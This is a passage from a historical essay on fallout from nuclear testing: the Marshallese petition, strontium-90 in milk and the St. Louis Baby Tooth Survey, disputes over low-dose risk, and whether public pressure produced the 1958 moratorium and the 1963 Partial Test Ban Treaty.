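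On 20 April representatives of the Marshallese congress petitioned the United Nations, which had placed the islands under American trusteeship. They asked for an end to the tests or, if that was impossible, for proper precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" in its reply, but defended the tests as necessary for peace and maintained that there was no medical reason to expect lasting harm. Kunkle and Ristvet reject much of what critics say about Bravo, but write that it is "clear beyond doubt" that the Rongelap evacuees, especially the children, suffered medically.

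The petition had some effect abroad. India questioned whether a trustee could legally test in its trust territory, and an American diplomat at the United Nations warned that it would be hard to keep the support of even close allies after another accident like Bravo. The islanders gained little. The United States let the people of Rongelap return in 1957 to a still-contaminated atoll, and paid the victims of Bravo nothing until the mid-1960s. In 1985 more than 300 people left Rongelap again, aboard a Greenpeace ship.

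### The tests continued

Operation Castle continued while the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew were in hospital. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation CASTLE* (1981) lists five more explosions by 14 May, including one of 11 megatons and another of 13.5. The task force cancelled two others, but for technical reasons. The Navy enlarged the danger area tenfold, which kept fishing boats farther from the explosions and closed more of the ocean to them. The United States then fired 17 bombs in the Marshall Islands in 1956 and 33 in 1958. Including the last five Castle shots, 55 of the 67 US tests there took place after the world had learned about fallout from Bravo.

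Officials changed how they talked about the bombs and, to some extent, how they built them. Strauss (1956), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, claimed real progress towards weapons with reduced fallout. Before the 1958 series, the White House prepared to invite scientists chosen by the United Nations to watch an explosion more than 90 per cent free of fallout, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Presidential Statement*. Commissioner Willard Libby wanted more of the debris to land near the test site so that less would travel round the world. He had sand loaded onto the barges in 1956, with no noticeable effect. In 1958 the task force moved one bomb from deep water onto a reef for the same purpose, accepting more fallout in the Marshall Islands to reduce it elsewhere.

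## Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

After Bravo, the American government could keep boats and islanders farther from its explosions, but the finest debris still came down in the rain. In the later 1950s, much of the argument about fallout turned to strontium-90, which was accumulating in cow's milk and in children's bones and teeth. Nobody fell visibly ill from it. The public learned about it from measurements by scientists and volunteers, and experts then disagreed widely about how many people it would harm.

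### From the bomb to the tooth

A large explosion carried strontium-90 into the stratosphere, ten kilometres or more above the ground, where it could stay for years before rain and snow brought it down. Some landed on grass, and some entered plants through their roots. Cows ate the grass, and because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, part of the strontium passed into their milk. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis. Children who drank the milk built the strontium into their growing bones and teeth.

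Strontium-90 gives off beta particles, which are fast electrons. Mangano (2011) explained in *Incisors in the heartland* that these particles can travel from the bone to the marrow, where blood cells form. Scientists therefore feared leukaemia as well as bone cancer.

The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it took in as it formed, while the strontium in bone changes over the years because bone slowly renews itself. The strontium in a crown therefore reflects what the child was eating as the crown formed and, for the part that forms before birth, what the mother was eating.

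Laboratories reported strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, or about 2.2 radioactive decays a minute. Dividing by the amount of calcium let them compare milk with bone and teeth, which contain far more calcium.

The chemist Harold Rosenthal, who analysed the St. Louis teeth, worked out how closely they followed the milk supply. In Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, the level in a tooth crown equals the level in milk multiplied by a constant, K. For a baby incisor, about 32 per cent of the crown forms before birth. The mother's whole diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk does, but only 0.18 of that ratio reaches the foetus. The other 68 per cent forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby lives on milk and takes up about 0.8 of the ratio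 in it. So

K = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

Some of these factors are estimates, but measurements of actual teeth gave almost the same value, 0.63. About 85 per cent of the strontium in an incisor's crown came from the milk the baby drank, and the other 15 per cent came through the mother. St. Louis milk averaged 20 picocuries in the first half of 1964, which implies about 12.6 in the incisors then forming. Rosenthal found the highest incisor average, 10.6, in children born in late 1963 and early 1964.

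### The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

The Atomic Energy Commission had been secretly measuring strontium-90 in human bodies since the early 1950s. According to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021), the commission's Project Sunshine collected more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that health agencies everywhere collect and test milk teeth, a more acceptable source because children shed them anyway.

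The US Public Health Service began testing milk from five areas in 1957, and the following year it reported that St. Louis had the highest strontium-90 level of the five. In the spring of 1958 Barry Commoner, a plant physiologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and other scientists and citizens founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. Women made up just over half of its 185 charter members, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The committee started the Baby Tooth Survey that December under the direction of Louise Reiss, a physician.

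The Public Health Service provided an initial grant of $197,454 over five years, so the federal government was paying for independent research into the effects of its own tests. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* notes that many committee members openly opposed testing, but that the committee never took an official position on it. Alvarez and Mangano describe the survey as deliberately combining research with a political movement. Both accounts can be true, since the committee could expect the facts to help opponents of testing without telling anyone what to conclude.

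Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries, dental surgeries and drugstores, and children's television programmes appealed for teeth. The mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and in the spring of 1960 the committee collected 10,000 teeth in a month. Each donor received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Some letters addressed only to "Tooth Fairy, St. Louis" reached the committee's office, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, which draws on the survey's archive.

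Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope with a card giving the child's date and place of birth and how the child had been fed as a baby. A dentist recorded the type of tooth and its condition. The researchers then pooled teeth from similar children and ground them to powder. At first a commercial laboratory in New Jersey measured the strontium-90. Washington University's own laboratory began work in 1961. Its counter was shielded with steel plates cut from the hull of a First World War battleship, because steel made before the atomic age contained no fallout that could affect the reading.

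The researchers had to pool the teeth because each one contained so little strontium-90. At 1951 levels, a gram of tooth calcium produced about one decay every two and a half minutes, and a baby incisor contains far less than a gram of calcium. The researchers could therefore report averages but could not tell parents how much strontium-90 was in their own child. They also could not answer a parent who asked the committee what strontium-90 was doing "in our children".

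In November 1961, Reiss published the first results in *Science* under the title *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. They came from 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bone that formed in the same surroundings contained strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could test teeth instead of bone, which they could get only from the dead. Among bottle-fed children, strontium-90 in incisors averaged 0.188 picocuries for those born in the second half of 1951 and 0.588 for those born in the second half of 1954.

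By the time collection ended in 1970, the survey had about 300,000 teeth, although published totals range from 250,000 to 320,000. Washington University's history reports that the researchers analysed almost all of them, but this cannot be right, because tens of thousands of untested teeth later turned up in storage.

### A threefold rise and a fifty-fold rise

Accounts of the survey give very different figures for the increase in strontium-90, chiefly because they compare children born in different years.

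| Birth years compared | Increase | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1951 and late 1954 | 3.1 times | Alvarez and Mangano, from Reiss's 1961 paper |
| 1951 and 1957 | 7 times | Alvarez and Mangano, from a 1963 paper by Rosenthal |
| 1950 and 1963 | 50 times | Mangano |
| 1950 and 1963 | 20 to 80 times | Alvarez and Mangano, from a 1969 paper by Rosenthal |
| 1945 and 1965 | 100 times | Washington University in St. Louis |

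Reiss's result, often described as a near tripling, was available to governments while they were negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The fifty-fold figure came too late to influence the treaty, which took effect in October 1963. Children lose their first incisors at about six or seven, so those born in 1963 shed theirs around 1970.

In 1963 the researchers could test naturally shed teeth only from children born up to about 1957, for whom Rosenthal reported a sevenfold rise. Rytomaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* confirms that the early St. Louis analyses covered births from 1949 to 1957. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that in 1963 the survey announced a thirtyfold rise. If it did, the figure was probably projected from milk readings, because children had not yet shed the teeth that could have shown so large a rise.

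The largest multiples also depend on a starting level close to zero. The peak of 10.6 picocuries is 56 times Reiss's average for late 1951, but a slightly higher early reading would reduce that multiple considerably. Rosenthal's later figure for children born in St. Louis in 1957, 2.79, is about 15 times the late 1951 average rather than seven times. Levels clearly rose, but a multiple is hard to interpret without the birth years and levels used to calculate it.

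### The dispute over low doses

None of these measurements showed that the children would become ill. Scientists knew that large doses of radiation caused leukaemia and other cancers, but they had to infer the effect of the small dose from milk. The Public Health Service assumed that radiation did no harm below a threshold dose. It calculated that a lifetime of drinking St. Louis milk would give a person about a quarter of the safe amount.

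Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate, thought that no amount of strontium-90 was safe. He and the geneticist Hermann Muller held that harm was proportional to dose all the way down to zero, a view now called the linear no-threshold model. On this view, a dose that poses little risk to any one person can still kill many people if enough are exposed.

Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission argued in a 1957 public letter to the physician Albert Schweitzer that the risk from fallout was very small compared with the risks people accepted in ordinary life, and worth taking for the sake of defence. Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the campaign to build the hydrogen bomb, made a similar argument in a televised debate with Pauling in February 1958. He said that fallout added only a small fraction to natural radiation and was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight (Paradowski,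 2023, *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing*).

A calculation with modern figures shows how both sides could be right about the arithmetic. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) gives a total dose from fission products of 4 million person-sieverts, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. Spread over the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963, that is

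4,000,000 ÷ 3,200,000,000 = 0.00125 sieverts, or 1.25 millisieverts each

This is roughly what a person receives from natural sources outside the body in a year. The US National Academies put the risk of cancer at between 5 and 20 per cent per sievert. At the lower figure, each person's risk is

0.00125 × 0.05 = 0.0000625, or one in 16,000

Teller could fairly call the risk to each person small, but across 3.2 billion people it comes to 200,000 cancers, or 800,000 at the higher figure, and about half of them would be fatal.

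The disagreement was therefore partly about biology and partly about who had the right to impose the risk. Libby's comparison with everyday dangers works best for dangers that people choose or benefit from. A child in India who drank contaminated milk gained nothing from American or Soviet weapons. Commoner wrote to Pauling in 1957 that the public should have the facts about fallout so that it could decide on policy itself. If the acceptable level of risk is a political choice, a weapons scientist's judgement on it carries no special authority, even if the figures behind it are correct.

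### Estimates of the deaths

Some of the highest estimates of the 1950s were for carbon-14. Neutrons from an explosion turn nitrogen in the air into this radioactive form of carbon, which has a half-life of 5,700 years and enters every living thing. Teller had promised "clean" bombs that would produce almost no fission products, but these would still release neutrons and so make carbon-14.

In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, then designing hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, estimated that carbon-14 from 50 megatons of tests would seriously harm about 330,000 people over thousands of years. Pauling estimated that 30 megatons would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects, as well as 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns. Both men had to assume a population for the distant future, and Sakharov chose 30 billion.

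Atmospheric tests released 440 megatons. Von Hippel scales Sakharov's estimate to that total, which gives about 3 million people, and compares it with a modern range of 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers from carbon-14. The figures agree partly by luck, since Sakharov assumed a much larger future population and a lower risk per sievert. The modern range depends on the linear model and includes people not yet born, because UNSCEAR expected 90 per cent of the carbon-14 dose to arrive after 2050.

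The humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid published a similar estimate in January 2026. Its *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* puts the eventual toll of atmospheric tests at two million or more deaths from cancer and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. The cancer figure falls within the range that von Hippel's doses and risks imply. The figure for heart attacks and strokes is less certain, because researchers know less about how low doses affect the heart and circulation.

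Later evidence has given less support to Pauling's predictions about birth defects. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute reported in American Scientist (2006) that decades of follow-up had found no inherited effects among the children of atomic bomb survivors or of people exposed to medical X-rays, though a small effect could have escaped detection. They also attributed a small but significant increase in leukaemia, thyroid cancer and some other tumours to fallout.

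A government study in the early 2000s led to an estimate of about 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States from the fallout of nuclear tests worldwide. Alvarez and Mangano object that it omitted strontium-90 and other particles that people swallowed or inhaled. The economist Keith Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, compared death rates in American counties before and after fallout from the Nevada tests reached them. He attributed hundreds of thousands of premature deaths to those tests, more than any increase in cancer could explain.

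Meyers's method does not depend on the linear model, but it assumes that fallout was the only relevant thing that changed in the affected counties. That assumption is uncertain because fallout came down mostly with rain, and heavily in some farming regions. The result is more than ten times the official estimate, and other researchers need to confirm it before it can replace figures based on dose.

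The extra cancers cannot be detected among the far larger number that would have occurred anyway, so the dispute over low doses has continued. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, von Hippel (2026) complained that the administration's hostility to regulation was giving visibility to a fringe theory that low doses of radiation are good for health.

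### What the stored teeth have shown since

The survey might have settled part of the question if it had followed its donors into adulthood. Its organisers wanted to, but measuring single teeth proved too difficult, and the federal and foundation grants ended in 1970. In 2001 staff at Washington University found boxes of untested teeth, nearly 100,000 in all and still attached to their cards, in a storage bunker outside the city. The university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a research group directed by Joseph Mangano and concerned mainly with nuclear reactors.

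In 2011 Mangano and a colleague compared incisors from 20 men who had died of cancer by the age of 50 with those of 40 healthy men. All of them had been bottle-fed and born between 1958 and 1960. The teeth of the men who died contained more than twice as much strontium-90. The difference is statistically significant, but the sample is very small and nobody has repeated the study. The difference is also surprisingly large. If such small doses had so strong an effect, the rise in strontium-90 between the early 1950s and the early 1960s should have made cancer conspicuously more common among children born late in that period than among those born a few years earlier. Mangano wrote that year that the work was not yet conclusive.

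Researchers at Harvard have since traced many of the donors and used their teeth to study lead exposure. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prenatal and Early Postnatal Lead Exposure, Sensitive Periods*, on an October 2025 study, links higher exposure before birth to major depression and anxiety in later adulthood. A second study, in February 2026, covered 715 donors and linked early exposure to worse cognitive function among the women. However, HealthDay's *Prenatal lead exposure linked to adulthood cognitive function* (2026) notes that donors with more lead did better on a vocabulary test. The Harvard group has not yet reported whether strontium-90 harmed the donors.

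### How the campaigners worked

The campaigners of the 1950s could not wait for such studies, and Pauling relied instead on the authority of scientists. On 15 May 1957 he spoke at Washington University about the leukaemia and genetic damage he expected fallout to cause. Afterwards he, Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, presented the United Nations with a list of 9,235 signatories from many countries.

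That is far fewer than the 30 million signatures collected in Japan, but these signatories had more to lose. Pauling had already lost federal funding for a research project. In 1960 a congressional subcommittee demanded the names of those who had helped him gather signatures, and he refused because many were young scientists with careers to protect. He and 17 others also sued the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to stop the tests, and he sent his book *No More War!* to every member of Congress.

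The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, formed in 1957 and bought newspaper advertisements. Its best-known advertisement appeared in the *New York Times* on 16 April 1962, nine days before the United States resumed atmospheric tests in the Pacific. The headline, "Dr. Spock Is Worried", ran under a photograph of Benjamin Spock looking down at a small girl. Millions of American parents had raised their children with the help of Spock's book on baby care. He was not an expert on radiation, but SANE relied on parents' trust in him as a doctor to convey his view that further tests would harm children.

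Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest on 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Organisers claimed that 50,000 women in 60 cities left their homes and jobs to take part, though the true number may have been much smaller. Many carried placards about contaminated milk. They went on to picket and lobby, usually presenting themselves as mothers rather than as members of a political movement. This made them harder to dismiss as communist sympathisers, although in December 1962 a congressional committee called several of them to testify about suspected communist sympathies.

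Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, treated strontium-90 like a product defect. It tested milk from about 50 places across the United States and published the results in March 1959, so that readers could look up the reading for a city near them. It did not tell them to stop buying milk, and Americans did not boycott milk as the Japanese had boycotted tuna. Parents could not easily replace the main source of calcium in a child's diet, and every dairy in the region had the same problem. One St. Louis parent reported a doctor's advice that freezing milk would halve its strontium-90, but this would not have worked because strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years.

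Consumers had no easy way to protect their families, and punishing dairy farmers would not have affected the government that tested the bombs. That left demanding an end to the tests, which SANE and Women Strike for Peace encouraged.

### Attention between explosions

An event like Bravo attracts sudden attention that fades as newspapers move on, but strontium-90 readings gave newspapers something new to report. The *New York Times* followed the level in St. Louis milk as it rose from 18.5 picocuries in January 1959 to 22.5 in March and 25 in October. Contamination rose even during the moratorium because debris from earlier explosions was still coming down from the stratosphere.

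The teeth extended this delay, because those shed in 1959 showed what children had absorbed around 1952, and people could expect higher figures from each later collection. The survey also involved the same families repeatedly, since a child has 20 milk teeth and the committee held collection drives twice a year. Mothers in St. Louis were reminded of fallout whenever they filled in a card for another lost tooth, whereas people who had only read about the Japanese fishermen could forget them.

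Sending in a tooth didn't necessarily mean a family was worried. It took almost no effort, and many children did it for the button. Some of their mothers' letters are anxious, but others are cheerful and full of jokes about loose teeth. The collection is good evidence that many people knew about strontium-90, but much weaker evidence that it would have influenced how they voted.

Measurement also drew public concern towards the fallout that was easiest to detect. Strontium-90 does not occur in nature, so any found in a tooth had plainly come from nuclear explosions. Carbon-14 was already present in every living thing, and by von Hippel's figures all the atmospheric tests up to 1980 added only about 2 per cent to the world's natural stock. Pauling and Sakharov expected carbon-14 from the tests to do more genetic damage than the fission products, but campaigners could not collect evidence of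 it from children as they could with strontium-90 in teeth.

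## Whether public pressure produced the 1958 halt and the 1963 treaty

The 1958 testing moratorium and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty both followed years of argument about fallout. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives most of the credit to protesters. In *The Power of Protest* (2004), he compares a history of nuclear restraint that omits the movement to a history of civil rights laws that omits the civil rights movement.

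The political scientist Thomas Graham reached a different view after collecting more than 500 opinion surveys. In *The Politics of Failure* (1989), Graham agrees that public opinion influenced both decisions but thinks that fear of fallout played only a limited part. He thinks it mattered more that most Americans would accept an end to testing if the Soviet Union stopped too.

### What Americans told the pollsters

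In March 1955 the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now. Eighty per cent said continue and 15 per cent said stop. Interviewers then asked those who said continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement ending such tests, and 62 per cent of them, or about half of everyone polled, said yes. Adding the 15 per cent who wanted to stop at once gives about 65 per cent in favour of a mutual ban, assuming that people willing to stop alone would also have accepted an agreement.

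About half the public therefore wanted to go on testing and would also have welcomed a treaty to end it. The two views are consistent, but a pollster who asked only one of the questions could report either a hawkish public or a dovish one. Graham's collection includes these questions:

| Date | Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup | Call off the rest of the hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
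| March 1955 | National Opinion Research Center | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Carry out this year's Pacific tests, or cancel them? | 62% carry out, 24% cancel |
| November 1959 | Gallup | Continue the agreement with Russia to stop testing next year? | 77% yes |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Start nuclear tests again this year? | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
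| September 1961 | Minnesota | Approve of the United States testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| April 1962 | Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 61% yes, 23% no |
| October 1963 | Iowa | Favour the test ban treaty? | 69% favour, 13% oppose |

The political scientist Eugene Rosi had concluded from polls like these that opinion was volatile, but much of the volatility disappeared when Graham separated questions about whether the United States should continue testing from questions about an agreement with Moscow. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60 per cent favoured continued testing, while an average of 67 per cent supported a mutual ban. Results still typically varied by about 14 percentage points around each average.

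Graham also maintains that Americans gave the moratorium little support, which is hard to reconcile with a Gallup poll from late 1959 in which 77 per cent wanted to continue it. The question described the halt as an agreement between the United States and Russia. Most Americans had opposed a halt by the United States alone, but once both sides had stopped testing, most wanted the halt to continue. Some may simply have preferred to leave things as they were.

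This support faded as relations with Moscow worsened. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the test ban talks stalled. By June 1961, when Kennedy and Khrushchev were at odds over Berlin, a majority of Americans favoured resuming tests, although the Soviet Union had not yet resumed its own. When it did, at the end of August, support for testing became almost unanimous.

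Americans were slower to support atmospheric tests. In November 1961, when the United States was testing only underground, Gallup found slightly more people against resuming atmospheric tests than in favour. By March 1962 more than 60 per cent were in favour. Kennedy announced early that month that he would resume them, and some people may have followed his lead.

People abroad were more willing than Americans to blame Washington for the collapse of the testing halt, although the Soviet Union had broken it. In September 1961 Gallup asked whether recent American actions were to blame for the Soviet decision to resume testing. Only 5 per cent of those polled in three large American cities said they were considerably to blame, compared with 16 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in New Delhi.

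### How much testing weighed with voters

Many histories describe Americans as frightened by fallout. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, recalls radioactive rain on Chicago in 1955 and a 1959 magazine series called "Fallout: The Silent Killer", and writes that a "full-blown fallout scare pervaded the nation". The share of Americans who could explain fallout in some detail rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, the largest gain in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear issue. In April 1957, 52 per cent thought that fallout from current tests was a real danger.

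Few of them made it a priority, however. When pollsters asked people to name the country's most important problem or the main election issue, between 1 and 5 per cent mentioned nuclear testing. Interest looked much higher when the interviewer raised the subject first. In March 1955, for example, 46 per cent claimed a great deal of interest in hydrogen bomb tests. In November 1961, just after a large Soviet series, 61 per cent told Gallup that there was not enough fallout in the air to endanger people. Only 15 per cent said that fears of fallout or nuclear war had affected their outlook or plans.

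Fallout was not the usual reason for supporting a ban, either. In state and national surveys from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave it as their reason for wanting to stop tests or approving a treaty. Graham concludes that historians have mistaken a small, active minority for the public as a whole, because rallies, editorials and letters leave more records than indifference does.

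The 1956 presidential election gave Eisenhower no reason to fear voters over testing. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Stevenson either called for a one-sided halt or failed to make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Eisenhower, who had seen confidential State Department polls, attacked the plan as one-sided and demanded strict verification. He won 41 states, and most political reporters thought the issue had hurt Stevenson. It probably did not decide the result, since only 17 per cent of Minnesotans called it a major election issue, but many voters disliked the idea of stopping first.

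### What Eisenhower and Dulles said in private

Wittner's case rests largely on what leaders told each other. One of the best-known examples is Eisenhower's reply to Edward Teller and other weapon scientists, who visited him on 24 June 1957 to argue for more tests. He said the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", meaning condemned by world opinion. The remark shows that he felt the pressure, but he did not give in to it. According to Graham, he had been inclined to accept a Soviet proposal to halt testing for two or three years until scientists persuaded him that further tests were needed, partly to develop a clean bomb.

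Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* add that during the visit Eisenhower suggested sharing the clean bomb with "the other fellow", and that Teller asked an aide to tell the president this was a bad idea. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was sceptical of the scientists and urged Eisenhower in a note not to reverse his position on a test ban. Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower talked cheerfully to reporters about "an absolutely clean bomb".

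By early 1958 some officials expected world opinion to force a halt. *Memorandum to the President* (1958), dated 14 February, complained that people widely saw an end to testing as "forced from a reluctant United States by the pressure of righteous world opinion". It recommended explaining the dangers of stopping and, if the United States eventually gave way, getting as many concessions as possible from Moscow.

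In March, American intelligence predicted that Khrushchev would announce a halt within days. Dulles suggested that Eisenhower act first by declaring that the United States did not intend to test for two years after the coming Pacific series, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*. Eisenhower made no such declaration. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* describes a telephone call on 25 March in which Lewis Strauss, still chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that Dulles had come round to Strauss's view. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished its most extensive test series yet, announced that it was stopping and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same.

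On 26 April, Dulles met four outside advisers on disarmament, and they agreed that only concrete actions could correct the picture of the United States as a militaristic nation. A memorandum by Dulles (State Department, 1958) described testing as a key to progress. In another State Department record from 1958, Strauss doubted that a halt would do much for America's reputation and pointed out that the goodwill from an earlier initiative, Atoms for Peace, had soon disappeared. The two men disagreed about how large the political penalty for testing was and how long it would last.

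In June, Strauss showed Dulles a schedule that included underground tests in Nevada that autumn. Dulles approved it but said he wanted to remain free to agree to a suspension once the Pacific series was over, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). On 10 July, Dulles and Eisenhower discussed the growing foreign pressure to stop testing. Dulles's assistant, Greene (1958), reported in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* that Eisenhower thought a political decision was probably coming soon, so he was inclined to tell the commission to add any further tests it really needed to the series already under way.

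On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations began, and might then renew the suspension. The Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the British government had all opposed the decision. The decision is good evidence of informal enforcement, because officials had privately cited foreign reaction as a reason to stop and the president then gave up tests his own experts wanted.

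The evidence for pressure from American voters is much weaker. Graham cites two earlier studies that credit foreign rather than American opinion with changing the State Department's position. Foreign opinion also included allied governments with interests of their own. Wittner quotes Dulles on "a popular and diplomatic pressure for limitation of armament" that Washington could not resist without losing its allies' goodwill and the support of many Americans. Dulles was speaking of arms limitation in general, and he did not separate protesters from diplomats.

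### Why the halt was cheaper in 1958

Eisenhower continued nuclear testing despite outcries in 1954 and 1957, but by August 1958 he had less to lose by stopping. His science adviser, James Killian, reported that the United States would lead the Soviet Union in warhead design once the Pacific series was complete. The Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department replied that the two countries' needs differed and that a lead was no reason to stop. Even so, Eisenhower could now argue that a halt would preserve an American advantage.

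American scientists had also shown in 1957 that they could test large devices underground, so the laboratories could continue testing even if a halt in the atmosphere became permanent. The physicist Hans Bethe had advised that seismic instruments could detect underground explosions, which answered the objection that Moscow would cheat. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a monitoring system was feasible. Strauss, the ban's most powerful opponent in Washington, stepped down in the middle of that year.

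The historian Benjamin Greene argues that Eisenhower had long wanted a test ban but heard mostly from scientists who opposed one, until he brought Killian and other independent scientists into the White House in late 1957. If Greene is right, public pressure strengthened the position of a president who was already sympathetic, and did less to change his mind than Wittner's account implies.

The prospect of a halt also encouraged more testing in the short run. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, according to Arms Control Wonk. Eisenhower's remark in July shows he was willing to bring tests forward because he expected to stop. The Soviet Union had likewise completed a large series before announcing its own halt.

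Public pressure made a halt desirable to Eisenhower and Dulles and probably led them to decide on one sooner. Pressure alone probably could not have done this, because it had failed when the United States had more to lose militarily by stopping and the Soviet Union was still testing.

### How the halt came apart

Eisenhower extended the halt in 1959 against the advice of his military and atomic energy officials. At the end of that year, after a bitter dispute between American and Soviet experts, he declared that the United States was free to test again but promised to give notice first. Nelson Rockefeller, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, called for a return to underground testing, and former president Truman supported him. By the time Eisenhower left office, he was advising Kennedy to resume testing.

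American officials thought their own public commitments put them at a disadvantage. In July 1960 the diplomat Douglas Dillon warned that Moscow might abandon the talks and declare its own moratorium. The Soviet Union could then "test at will", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, while the United States would have to announce any resumption. Dillon worried about small underground tests, which outsiders might not detect. A halt that relied on publicity would therefore restrain the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could more easily cheat in secret.

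When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it did so openly. It exploded about 50 bombs in the atmosphere within 60 days, and foreign protests did not stop it. The United States and Britain quickly proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which Khrushchev rejected. Graham considers the proposal purely public diplomacy. The Americans then began testing underground, completing 20 tests in about six months.

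Kennedy was slower to resume atmospheric testing. At a National Security Council meeting in November 1961, he doubted "that we could ever test in Nevada again for domestic political reasons". Stevenson, by then ambassador to the United Nations, warned of difficulties at Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands. Wittner cites these remarks as evidence that the administration felt besieged by protest. But the United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, mainly around Christmas Island and Johnston Island, and in July it fired four small devices at or just above the ground in Nevada. Fear of the public reaction delayed the tests and probably influenced where most of them took place, but did not prevent them.

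Graham argues that Eisenhower and Kennedy gave their opponents an issue to use against them by accepting a halt that most Americans did not want. This is doubtful for the whole moratorium, since 77 per cent supported the halt in 1959. It fits 1961 better, because most Americans favoured testing again by that summer, and continuing to hold back after the Soviet explosions would have hurt Kennedy politically.

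### Why the treaty stopped at underground tests

The 1963 treaty banned the tests that frightened people and allowed those that mostly did not, which suggests that public concern about fallout shaped its scope. Some earlier proposals support this. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles and the Chairman* records that in May 1958 Strauss told Dulles that, if it was politically important, the United States could announce that it would test in future only under conditions that assured no fallout. Strauss opposed a test ban and was offering to eliminate fallout so that testing could continue.

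The difficulty of verification also favored the same compromise. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, but telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake was harder. Bethe had based his advice on data from a single test series, but nobody told Eisenhower this at the first briefing. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the Livermore weapons laboratory later found that underground tests would be much harder to detect than the experts in Geneva had assumed. Eisenhower became more cautious about overruling his officials.

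American and British politicians were soon considering a ban that would still allow underground tests. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee proposed one within months of the Geneva conference. Another State Department document, *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, shows that in 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, thought the three options were to ban atmospheric tests, press Moscow to accept an agreement, or break off the talks. Eisenhower later proposed a limited treaty, which Moscow rejected.

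Kennedy at first returned to seeking a comprehensive ban. Graham found that neither the science nor the country's need for tests had changed, and that a main reason for the return was the belief among Kennedy's advisers that the public must see the United States working for such a ban. Public opinion thus pushed the administration's declared position beyond a ban on tests that produced fallout. The comprehensive ban failed because Moscow resisted inspections on its territory and many senators opposed any treaty that covered underground tests.

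By August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had proposed a draft limited treaty close to the final one. The crisis therefore cannot explain why the treaty did not ban underground tests.

Concerns about verification and fallout both favoured exempting underground tests, so the exemption is not evidence of which mattered more. The treaty's rule against underground tests whose debris crosses a border is better evidence. A treaty designed only around what instruments could detect would have had little need for this rule, but it makes sense as a response to people's objection to contamination from other countries' bombs. Toshihiro Higuchi, a historian of the fallout controversy, likewise treats the treaty as the result of a long political struggle over how much contamination people should have to accept.

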